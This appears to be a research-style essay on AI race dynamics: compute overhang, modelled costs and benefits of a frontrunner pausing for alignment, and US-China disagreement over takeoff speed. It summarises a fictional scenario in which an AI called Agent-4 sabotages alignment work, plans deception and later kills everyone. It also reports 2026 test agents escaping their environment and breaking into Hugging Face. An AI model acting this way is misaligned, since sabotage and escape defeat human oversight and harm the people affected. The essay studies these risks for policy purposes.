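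Readers suggested warships as an example. Treaties limited battleship building between the world wars, and one commenter calculated that American carrier strength grew more than eightfold during the Second World War. The author replied that the naval data were unreliable and that a navy's size depends mostly on the international situation. Another reader pointed out that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, with or without the treaties.

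The search is only weak evidence against an overhang in AI, because countries have rarely paused work on an important technology together, so there are few cases in which an overhang could have appeared. Deep learning may be a better precedent. One participant noted that researchers have often beaten earlier results soon after getting better hardware, just by trying methods that the old hardware couldn't run.

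### What happened after 2023

Developers have followed the first half of Altman's advice. According to Gan, the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. Lovely's figure of a hundred-millionfold increase between 2010 and early 2024 implies nearly the same pace. If the trend has continued, training compute has grown about 150-fold since OpenAI's statement. Lovely describes demand so far ahead of supply that chips were hard to get, so developers did not wait for idle chips before scaling up. OpenAI has also begun to design its own chips, and in June 2026 it unveiled Jalapeño, a chip for running models. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) describes it as a way to make models do more, faster and more cheaply. By the logic of the backfire model, lower running costs mean more AI researchers at the start of a takeoff.

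So, as Altman hoped, no large stock of idle chips has built up, but there is still room for a jump in training compute. If final training runs took only a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, as the estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues implies, the company could have done a run up to ten times larger by giving up its experiments. A tenfold increase equals about 20 months of growth at the historical rate.

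AI research has also sped up gradually so far. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since it began counting in January 2025 (Fortune, 2026). More than half of the successful tasks that took its agents four to eight hours still needed a person to step in. These facts fit a slow takeoff, but they don't show that racing made it slow, because nobody knows how many chips the world would have built without the race.

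The hope that an early start would make coordination easier has held up less well. A commenter on *Planning for AGI and beyond* objected that ChatGPT had greatly accelerated the race, and that short timelines help coordination only if companies use them to coordinate. Chinese developers are now close behind, so coordination would have to extend beyond a small group of Western companies. Even the American companies that signed the White House Accord did not agree on speed.

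The argument holds now only if a slowdown would barely affect growth in the supply of chips. That is plausible for a slowdown of a few months, because builders would finish data centres they had already started, but less so for one of several years, because companies buy chips to profit from AI. Developers would also have to be free to use the whole backlog of chips at once, and the danger of each step would have to rise steeply with its speed. The case for continuing research on algorithms is stronger than the case for buying more chips, but only if the research uses up discoveries that AI would otherwise make in a burst.

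Even then, the argument would not support racing through the takeoff. Altman expected that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures. Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026, and in September the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress to make time for safety work. If the takeoff has begun, this is the period for which the 2023 argument was meant to save time.

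## Would a frontrunner spend its lead on alignment?

Altman's case for an early start assumed that developers would slow down when it mattered most, and many plans for building superhuman AI rest on the same assumption. In these plans, a careful company gets ahead of its rivals, then slows down when its systems are about to surpass human researchers. It uses its lead for alignment, which means making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. By then, AI would be able to do much of the research. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published plans in which AI helps people supervise and align stronger AI.

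Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* follows a hypothetical developer called Magma up to the point where its staff would have much less influence over events. That point could come when developers coordinate a long pause, or when safe AI replaces human researchers, because such AI could devise safety methods and keep sharing them with other developers. Either outcome would be a worthwhile result of Magma's lead.

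### Two months or ten years

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario from 2025, contains two versions of this decision. OpenBrain, an invented American company, has 20 percent of the world's AI compute, and its AI speeds up research 25-fold. DeepCent, its Chinese rival, is two months behind, with 10 percent of the compute and a tenfold speed-up. In September 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds circumstantial evidence that its newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. Adding noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their alignment work, as if they had been using some of their ability to sabotage it. Probes of the system's internal workings pick up thoughts about deception and AI takeover.

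In one ending of the AI Futures Project's scenario, OpenBrain races on. The American government deploys the AI throughout the military, and the AI eventually kills everyone with a bioweapon. In the other ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to slow down. Outside researchers join the project, catch copies of Agent-4 contradicting one another, and persuade OpenBrain to go back to an older model. OpenBrain then trains a system whose reasoning people can read. This system speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

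This uses up the lead within two months. By December the two companies' systems are about equally capable, and OpenBrain pulls ahead again only because the President effectively shuts down the five trailing American projects and has most of their compute sold to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises to 50 percent, five times DeepCent's. When superintelligence arrives in April 2028, some people still beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close and OpenBrain carries on. The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down is the better choice, but it doesn't recommend this ending as a plan. A scenario can't show what a real company would do, but this one does show how little safety work a two-month lead allows, even in a story that goes well.

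The AI Futures Project published its actual recommendation, *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan slows research, requires more transparency from laboratories and spreads power across more companies and countries. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) calls the plan a wish list. No company has a ten-year lead, so a delay of that length requires an agreement.

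*Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, from Forethought, argues that an agreement to delay superintelligence creates its own danger. Compute keeps growing during the delay. Companies can research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. A cheater could therefore use all the banned techniques at once. Forethought thinks one secret project could reach superintelligence within a week, and that a growing number of companies and countries could attempt this during the 2030s.

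A review of the plan, *Plan A by AI 2040*, questions whether the speed of such an explosion is a major cause of risk. What developers know about alignment when it starts may also matter, and ten years of research should add to that knowledge. The review also notes that an explosion need not run at maximum speed, because people and AI systems have some influence over it. The same disagreement affects the smaller question of what a single company can achieve in a few months.

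### What a month of safety work buys

Gan's takeoff model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* can put rough numbers on this, although its laboratories choose one pace for the whole takeoff and so never have a lead to spend. Suppose a frontrunner goes at full speed until it is halfway up the model's capability index, three months from the end of the takeoff. Most of the danger is still ahead, and the chance of catastrophe would be 65 percent if it continued at full speed.

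The frontrunner now stops capability research and moves that compute to safety, which raises the safety share from 5 to 55 percent. In the model, safety knowledge then grows a little over twice as fast, and each month of work cuts the danger of everything still ahead by 17 percent. But the laboratory also has to live with the systems it already has, which are dangerous by this stage. In the first month, the work removes 17.6 percentage points of hazard and the exposure adds 4.9, for a net gain of about 13. After m months of pause, the total hazard from the halfway point on is

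1.04 × 0.83^m + 0.29 × (1 − 0.83^m)

The first part is the danger of finishing the takeoff, and the second is the danger of waiting. The calculation leaves out the chips that arrive during the pause, which would make the restart faster. The last column of the table shows the case where AI has tripled the pace of safety research, roughly as much as it has sped up capability research by this stage of the model.

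| Length of pause | Chance of catastrophe from the halfway point | Same, if AI triples the pace of safety research |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 65% | 65% |
| **3 months** | 51% | 24% |
| **12 months** | 31% | 9% |

Three months of AI-assisted work therefore achieve more than a year of ordinary work. This is the best argument for saving a lead until AI is good enough to help. Without that help, the leader should pause much earlier. If it spends three months on ordinary safety work at the very start of takeoff, the chance of catastrophe over the whole period is 55 percent, compared with 66 percent if it waits until halfway. If AI has tripled the pace of safety research by then, the later pause is better, and the chance of catastrophe is 46 percent.

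A leader can also wait too long to pause. From about six weeks before the end of the takeoff, holding the current systems adds more hazard than ordinary safety work removes, so pausing makes things worse. OpenBrain avoids part of this problem by going back to an older, less dangerous model, but it loses capability as well as time.

### What the month costs

Each month of pause also shortens the leader's head start by a month. In Gan's baseline, where the winner gets a payoff of 4 and each loser gets 1, a leader twelve months ahead of two rivals tied for second wins 55 percent of the time. If it pauses for a month and they don't, its chance of winning falls to 53 percent and its expected payoff falls from 2.65 to 2.60, a loss of 2.1 percent. Collecting the payoff a month later reduces its value by another 0.25 percent. For a leader only three months ahead, the total loss is 2.7 percent.

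The leader gains less from safety work than a lab on its own did. Each of the three takeoffs accounts for a third of the industry's danger, so the leader's first month of safety work removes only 4.3 points of the hazard it faces.

| Month of the pause | Hazard removed (points) | Cost with a 3-month lead | Cost with a 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 4.3 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
| **Second** | 3.5 | 2.7% | 2.4% |
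| **Third** | 2.9 | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| **Fourth** | 2.4 | 2.7% | 2.5% |

Both leaders end their pause after three months. By then the one with the short lead has used all of it, while the other is still nine months ahead. Faster safety research would reduce the danger more in those three months but would hardly lengthen the pause, because the work would reach diminishing returns sooner.

The size of the lead matters far more when the race is nearly winner-take-all. With a contest sensitivity of 1 a month, a leader three months ahead wins 91 percent of the time. A one-month pause would lower that to 79 percent and cut the leader's payoff by about 10 percent, so it doesn't pause. A leader twelve months ahead pauses for seven months, because its chance of winning barely falls until its lead has shrunk to about five months.

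If a rule paused three evenly matched laboratories at the same time, they would lose only 0.25 percent per month, and the first month would remove the full 13 points. They would therefore want to pause for about 22 months.

The example also assumes that the rivals won't slow down if the leader does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, however, a leader could gain by slowing down if it expected the follower to slow down too after catching up.

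### When only one laboratory holds back

Gan's own calculation starts with three evenly matched laboratories, limits one of them to spending a low share of its compute on research for the whole takeoff, and lets the other two respond. The next table compares the result with that of a rule that sets the same share for all three. Without any restraint, all three spend half their compute on research and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

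| Research share of the restrained laboratory | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.06%** | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| **5%** | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| **10%** | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One laboratory's restraint achieves between 27 and 30 percent of what the common rule does. Most of the shortfall arises because the other two laboratories, running at full speed, would still leave a 60 percent chance of catastrophe even if the first removed all of its own risk.

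The rivals in the first row slow down somewhat because each now has nearly an even chance of the prize. A month's head start raises a rival's expected payoff by about 2.25 percent, compared with 2.5 percent in a three-way race, so the hazard reduction it requires to accept a month's delay falls from 8.3 to about 7.5 points. If the prize were worth less than three times a laboratory's ordinary business, a small cut by one laboratory would instead make its rivals speed up.

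In Gan's model, laboratories gain nothing from one another's safety work, which may understate what a frontrunner can do. Magma's safe AI would hand out its methods. If everything the leader learned protected its rivals' takeoffs as well as its own, the first month of pause would be worth 13 points to it instead of 4.3, and in the example it would pause for nine months instead of three. The rivals would have to receive the methods before their own dangerous stretch and be willing to use them. There is time for this if the leader is still several months ahead when it finishes, but not if it has spent its whole lead.

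A company can also do more safety research without delaying any new capability, by taking compute from its customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, estimates that this could cut the chance of catastrophe in the same scenario from 75 to 51 percent. Customers would lose 11.5 percent of the services they would otherwise receive during the takeoff, or about two months' worth. The best rule Gan tested, which also slowed capability research, did less than one percentage point better.

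That paper considers a single laboratory under a regulator and represents its rivals by a limit on delay. A company in a real race would worry about losing its customers. Gan's answer also changes if much of the compute that research frees up at the end of the takeoff can't go to customers. Finishing early is then worth less to customers, so slowing research becomes the better way to free up resources for alignment.

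### Would the leader know when to stop?

A company has to guess how far ahead it is, because its rivals keep their best models in-house. *AI 2027* starts with the other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain, a wide range for a plan measured in months. In the smooth contest, a wrong guess does little harm, because the leader pauses for three months either way. If the race is nearly winner-take-all, a company that believes it is twelve months ahead pauses for seven. If it is only three months ahead, its chance of winning is less than 1 percent instead of 91 percent. A cautious board would therefore assume a smaller lead than its best estimate and might not pause at all.

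A leader may also always think its rival is too close for it to slow down. A company that gives this reason today, when its rival is a few months behind, can give it again next year, as OpenBrain does in April 2028. Governments reason the same way. Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said in September 2026 that the United States can't pause because China won't, and that "nothing else matters" if China pulls ahead. He was describing a winner-take-all race. In the smoother contest, which fits the commercial evidence better, even a leader three months ahead gains by spending that time on alignment, so a close rival is a weaker excuse for not slowing down. The excuse is stronger for states that expect the winner to dominate the loser.

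Even a company willing to stop needs a signal to do so, and developers have not agreed on one. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on measurements of recursive self-improvement and loss of control when there are no agreed methods for evaluating either. The framework leaves a government testing centre to develop these methods later, together with the companies it would evaluate. OpenBrain's committee also has only ambiguous evidence, and splits six to four.

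The think tank IFP suggests that regulators decide in advance which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from that work into safety research, or into spreading existing AI through the economy. Setting the rule early takes the decision away from people who would stand to lose by it at the time. Regulators would still need a way to measure how far research has been automated, and indicators such as Anthropic's R&D Automation Index are only a start.

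Finally, AI companies put most of their human researchers on capabilities today, and they may well use human-level AI the same way, particularly if a rival is close. In 2023 OpenAI promised to spend 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Less than a year later, Jan Leike complained that his alignment team was short of compute.

One reply is that a small, fixed share of researchers might be enough. If AI multiplies the number of researchers a hundredfold, 5 percent of them can do a great deal of alignment work. If capability research also needs more compute than alignment research does, extra labour may speed up alignment more, but the AI Futures Project notes that some alignment research needs large amounts of compute.

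The group would rather not leave the split to the companies, and suggests that the government could require them to use a minimum share of compute for customers and another for safety research. Requiring 100 percent for customers would amount to a pause. An inspector can tell whether chips are serving customers or training models, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research, and genuine safety work sometimes advances capabilities too.

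### What the companies did in 2026

OpenAI did hold back some of its work in the summer of 2026, after agents it was testing got out of their intended environment in July and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, published in August, reports that the company had stopped one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) says that its largest planned training run of that kind waited until 28 August.

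The pause was a response to an incident and lasted weeks. OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost much of its lead, since on 3 September it began to release GPT-6 Astra, which it presented as a large advance. The pause did show that a leading company can stop some of its work without waiting for its rivals to do the same. It doesn't tell us whether a company would stop for longer, before an accident, when doing so would visibly weaken its position.

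People inside the companies went much further that month. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 percent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. His colleague Jacob Coxon resigned, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly.

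Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, also from September, comes closest to the plan. As Gan summarises it, Amodei wants developers to use the time gained from slower progress for safety research. The news agency ANI reported three steps in his proposal: outside evaluators working inside the laboratories, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step whatever others did. Outside evaluators might make an agreement easier to keep, but they don't slow development themselves.

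Amodei's other two steps depend on rivals, as Gan's results suggest they should. He is therefore proposing a common rule and not spending Anthropic's lead. Axios also quotes a sceptic, the New York legislator Alex Bores, who says technology companies have long called for one thing while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require outside audits.

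## What happens when rivals disagree about takeoff speed?

Most race models give all rivals the same beliefs about how fast AI will advance, but even people who expect human-level AI within a few years disagree about what happens next. AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that this disagreement lies behind most disputes about how dangerous AI is. She imagines AI that can do all the intellectual work of scientists by 2028. On the fast view, self-improvement in software soon leads to technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, AI must also automate the physical production of chips before the feedback takes hold, so the same change takes years. Sceptics expect little or no acceleration. Depending on which view is right, a six-month lead in AI might therefore mean a lead in weapons technology of anywhere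 from six months to centuries.

Suppose a rival thinks takeoff will be fast with probability p. If it races and takeoff is fast, it gains w. If takeoff is slow, it loses d, because it would have earned more by getting people to use existing AI widely. Racing pays if p × w is greater than (1 − p) × d, or

p > d / (w + d)

Suppose racing gains w = 9 if takeoff is fast and loses d = 1 if it is not. Racing is then worthwhile only if the probability of a fast takeoff, p, is above 10 percent. A rival who puts p at 40 percent expects to gain 3 by racing, while one who puts it at 5 percent expects to lose 0.5. The first trains ever larger models and the second puts AI into factories, although they face the same payoffs and neither has made a mistake. Both beliefs are easy to defend because expert forecasts of advanced AI differ by decades.

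The cutoff is low because the prize is large, so a rival can race even if it thinks a fast takeoff is unlikely. If the runner-up did nearly as well as the winner, w might be only 1, and the cutoff would be 50 percent.

### What a doubting rival is worth

The believer also benefits if its rival stays doubtful. Suppose each side gains 9 from a fast takeoff if both race, and a lone racer gains 20 because it keeps the whole prize and has more time for safety work. The believer then expects 7.4 if the doubter stays out and 3 if the doubter races too. It would give up as much as 4.4 to keep its rival doubtful, so it has a strong reason to hide evidence for a fast takeoff, such as an internal test in which AI did research without help.

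Hiding the evidence may not be enough to keep the doubter out of the race, because the doubter can also learn from the believer's decision to race. Suppose the doubter thinks the believer would build enormous data centres with 80 percent probability if a fast takeoff were coming, since the believer's researchers would have seen signs of it, and with 30 percent probability otherwise. When the data centres go up, the doubter's belief in a fast takeoff should rise from 5 to 12 percent, which is above the cutoff, so the believer's spending alone is enough to bring the doubter into the race.

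Evidence of a fast takeoff may also be evidence of danger. Suppose the doubter learns that a fast takeoff has a chance c of ending in a disaster, which would cost it the prize and 10 more. Its gain from racing falls from 9 to

9 × (1 − c) − 10 × c

If c is 30 percent, the gain is 3.3 and the cutoff rises to 23 percent. If c is above 47 percent, the doubter never races, however likely it thinks a fast takeoff is. A believer who wants joint restraint therefore has a reason to publish what it knows about the dangers. But publishing helps only if the doubter can avoid the disaster by staying out. If the believer's own project would cause the disaster anyway, the danger doesn't affect the doubter's choice, as in Tan's preemption game.

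### Restraint at a discount

Disagreement can make a bargain cheaper. Suppose the believer offers to pay the doubter for a promise never to race. If a fast takeoff comes, the doubter has an 80 percent chance of noticing in time to join, and joining is worth 9 to it. The doubter puts the probability of a fast takeoff at 5 percent, so it expects the promise to cost it 0.05 × 0.8 × 9, or 0.36. The believer puts the probability at 40 percent and gains 11 more in a fast takeoff if it is the only racer, so it values the promise at 0.4 × 0.8 × 11, or about 3.5. Both sides expect to gain at any price between 0.36 and 3.5. If the doubter also put the probability at 40 percent, it would ask for at least 2.9.

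The same doubt can prevent a deal that requires both sides to give something up. Suppose an agreement with inspections would be worth 10 to each side in a fast takeoff, and each side values the secrets it would expose at 1. The believer expects a benefit of 4 and would sign, but the doubter expects 0.5 and would refuse unless the believer offered it something it wanted for other reasons, such as lower tariffs. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* describes a summit in September 2026 at which the United States and China agreed to a dialogue on AI and to tariff cuts covering $30 billion. Nothing in the account suggests that one was offered in exchange for the other, but a package of this kind could persuade a doubter to sign.

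A doubter that promises restraint in return for a small payment may not keep its promise. If it accepts 1 and a fast takeoff then begins, it gains 9 by breaking the promise. The believer would need a way to enforce the promise after the doubter changes its mind, such as monitoring the doubter's chips or spreading the payments over many years.

### When the doubter changes its mind

Suppose the doubter is twelve months behind when it becomes convinced, and the leader is three months from the blow-up date of its growth curve. The doubter would need 25 times the leader's compute to arrive at the same time, by the earlier formula for catching up. It can no longer win the race, so it has to accept defeat, bargain or attack.

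Political scientists have studied why a state in this position might attack. War destroys things that the two sides could have divided between them, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon gave one reason they might not reach it. A rising state cannot commit to not using its future strength, so a declining state may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued more generally that bargaining fails when power shifts so far and so quickly that the rising state cannot compensate the declining one in time.

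For example, suppose two states share benefits of 10 a year, and each year's benefits are worth 10 percent less today than those of the year before. The whole stream is worth 100. Either state can fight for all of it, at a cost of 10 to each side. Each has an even chance of winning today, so war is worth 40 to the follower. Next year, a takeoff will raise the leader's chance of winning to 95 percent. The leader could then get 85 by fighting, so the follower can expect at most 15 from peace, worth 13.5 today. Even if the leader gives up all of this year's benefits, the follower gets only 23.5 from peace, so it attacks.

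If the leader's chance rises by five points a year for nine years instead, the two can stay at peace, but the leader has to give the follower 8.5 of the first year's 10 and a little less each year after that. In a one-year shift, peace is impossible if the leader's chance jumps above about 77 percent.

A doubter does not expect to decline, so it neither attacks nor asks for compensation. When it changes its mind, it sees the whole shift in power at once, and the leader may have one year to make up for it instead of nine. In December 2025, the American policy analyst Dean Ball was glad that China's leaders didn't seem convinced of AGI's importance, but worried that the later a country comes to such a view, "the higher the cost you have to pay".

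A follower that comes to believe in fast takeoff very late may be too weak to fight. If the leader's chance of winning has reached 70 percent, war is worth only 20 to the follower, less than the 23.5 the leader could offer. The most dangerous time is when the follower can still stop the leader's project but expects to lose that ability soon.

Disagreement is also dangerous when the leader is the one who doubts that takeoff will be fast. A leader that expects the odds to stay even would see no reason to offer more than 4 a year. A follower that expects to lose five points a year would need 8.5 to stay at peace, and each would think the other's position unreasonable.

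### The security dilemma

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. Policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence, an attack might not destroy the rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over something that looks harmless. But states might still risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the rival's AI was clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. On this account, the risk of war could rise suddenly if proof of a takeoff overcame the scepticism that had helped to prevent it.

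Katzke and Futerman suggest that a state might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against AI infrastructure, rather than nuclear weapons, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They think this option could make an attack more likely, because the attacker would expect a milder response. Rendall and colleagues add that much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, so an AI race could make a crisis there more likely to end in war.

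Some describe the situation as a security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe, and their responses leave everyone worse off. AI makes this harder to manage because governments cannot count AI capabilities as they count missiles. Two governments can look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead, and both may expect to win a war.

The three risks in the title are that a country loses the race, that the race starts a war, and that people lose control of AI. Rendall and colleagues think that American talk of a race could start one, because China does not appear to be racing towards superintelligence but might feel compelled to. They recommend sharing solutions to the alignment problem, since no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive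 action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A state that doubts its rival's view of takeoff speed could accept such help without changing its mind.

### Is China a doubter?

China's public plans mostly concern adoption. In August 2025 the government released "AI Plus", a plan to spread AI through the economy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here*, Sheehan expected the plan to become the Communist Party's largest effort to direct money, chips and talent into AI in the coming years. He took its focus on applications as a sign that they remain the top priority. An official cited in VietnamPlus' *Ngành AI Trung Quốc vượt 180 tỷ USD* (2026) said that more than 30 percent of China's large manufacturers were using AI by December 2026.

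American companies have spent more visibly on frontier AI. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026. It also found that Chinese developers talked less about AGI, with exceptions such as DeepSeek's founder. The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also see none of the secrecy and strict control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

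Other analysts think this underrates China's ambition. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argues that the Party is pursuing adoption and AGI together. The state builds computing centres and funds research, and expects companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to put breakthroughs to use. The evidence includes a 2025 speech in which Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. But Wu may have had commercial reasons to say so, and his speech is weak evidence of what the Party's leaders think.

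China's official language on AGI changed in March 2026, when its 15th Five-Year Plan included a call to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, notes that the plan treats AGI separately from general-purpose large models, so the term no longer means only versatile software. A professor who works on AGI had briefed the Politburo in April 2025, at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping. Even so, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not convinced.

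Qian's account also shows why someone can believe in AGI without expecting a fast takeoff. Many Chinese scientists expect AI to improve itself, but through robots that act in the physical world and learn from the results. This process is far slower than self-improvement through software alone, and it resembles Cotra's slow view. A country could therefore commit to AGI and still see little reason to hurry.

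Chinese laboratories may be closer to the American approach than their language suggests. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, claimed in February 2026 that AI wrote 80 percent of its new code. Anthropic reported a similar share for May. Another Chinese laboratory said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither Chinese laboratory called this recursive self-improvement. Qian does not think they are hiding anything, since automated coding is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But a foreign government that looks only for terms like "recursive self-improvement" could underestimate what they are doing.

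Scarce chips make Chinese restraint harder to interpret. A rival that is unlikely to win has less to gain from racing, even if it expects a fast takeoff. If a shortage cuts w from 9 to 4, the cutoff for racing rises from 10 to 20 percent, and a country that puts p at 15 percent does not race. It behaves like a country that doubts a fast takeoff, but it would start racing once it had enough chips. Sheehan also does not rule out a less visible programme, and a government that expected a fast takeoff would have reason to hide one.

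### What does Washington believe?

The American side is divided as well. Researchers at leading American laboratories widely expect AI to take over much of AI research. In November 2026, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" and warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. The government describes the race as decisive but has not consistently acted as if it were. Donald Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", according to GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* (2026). Yet Rendall and colleagues note that his administration had repeatedly loosened controls on chip exports and even allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China under certain conditions. A government that thought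 a fast takeoff was very likely would probably not have sold its rival the most important input.

The two governments use different names for their new dialogue, which could suggest a difference in belief. The American government calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, called it the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

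However, the names are weak evidence of either side's views on takeoff. China had already described the planned talks as an intergovernmental dialogue on AI in May, as TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* shows, so it kept its own term. Trump uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind. He was describing products that people already use when he told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November that Americans had invented it and that it was already bringing prosperity (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026).

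The two governments have since agreed on measures that even a doubter could accept. Bessent said in November that they were setting up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and expected to compare methods for testing models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that after Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. These measures are useful against accidents with today's AI, but they don't limit how fast anyone may develop it.

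Larger concessions look less likely. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates cooperation. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The model implies that these restrictions give China less reason to race now, but leave it further behind if it later becomes convinced that takeoff will be fast, which is when a sudden shift in power is most dangerous.

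Chinese views may already be changing. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that on 16 November *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. He says Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The *Qiushi* article does not call for a slowdown, and some readers may see it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Jacquesthibs also reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", though his impression is that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than superintelligence.

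If China's leaders came to share the journal's fear, they would change two beliefs at once. In the model, a government that put p at 40 percent and the chance of disaster at 30 percent would race. One that put the chance of disaster at 50 percent would hold back, but only if it expected the United States to hold back too.
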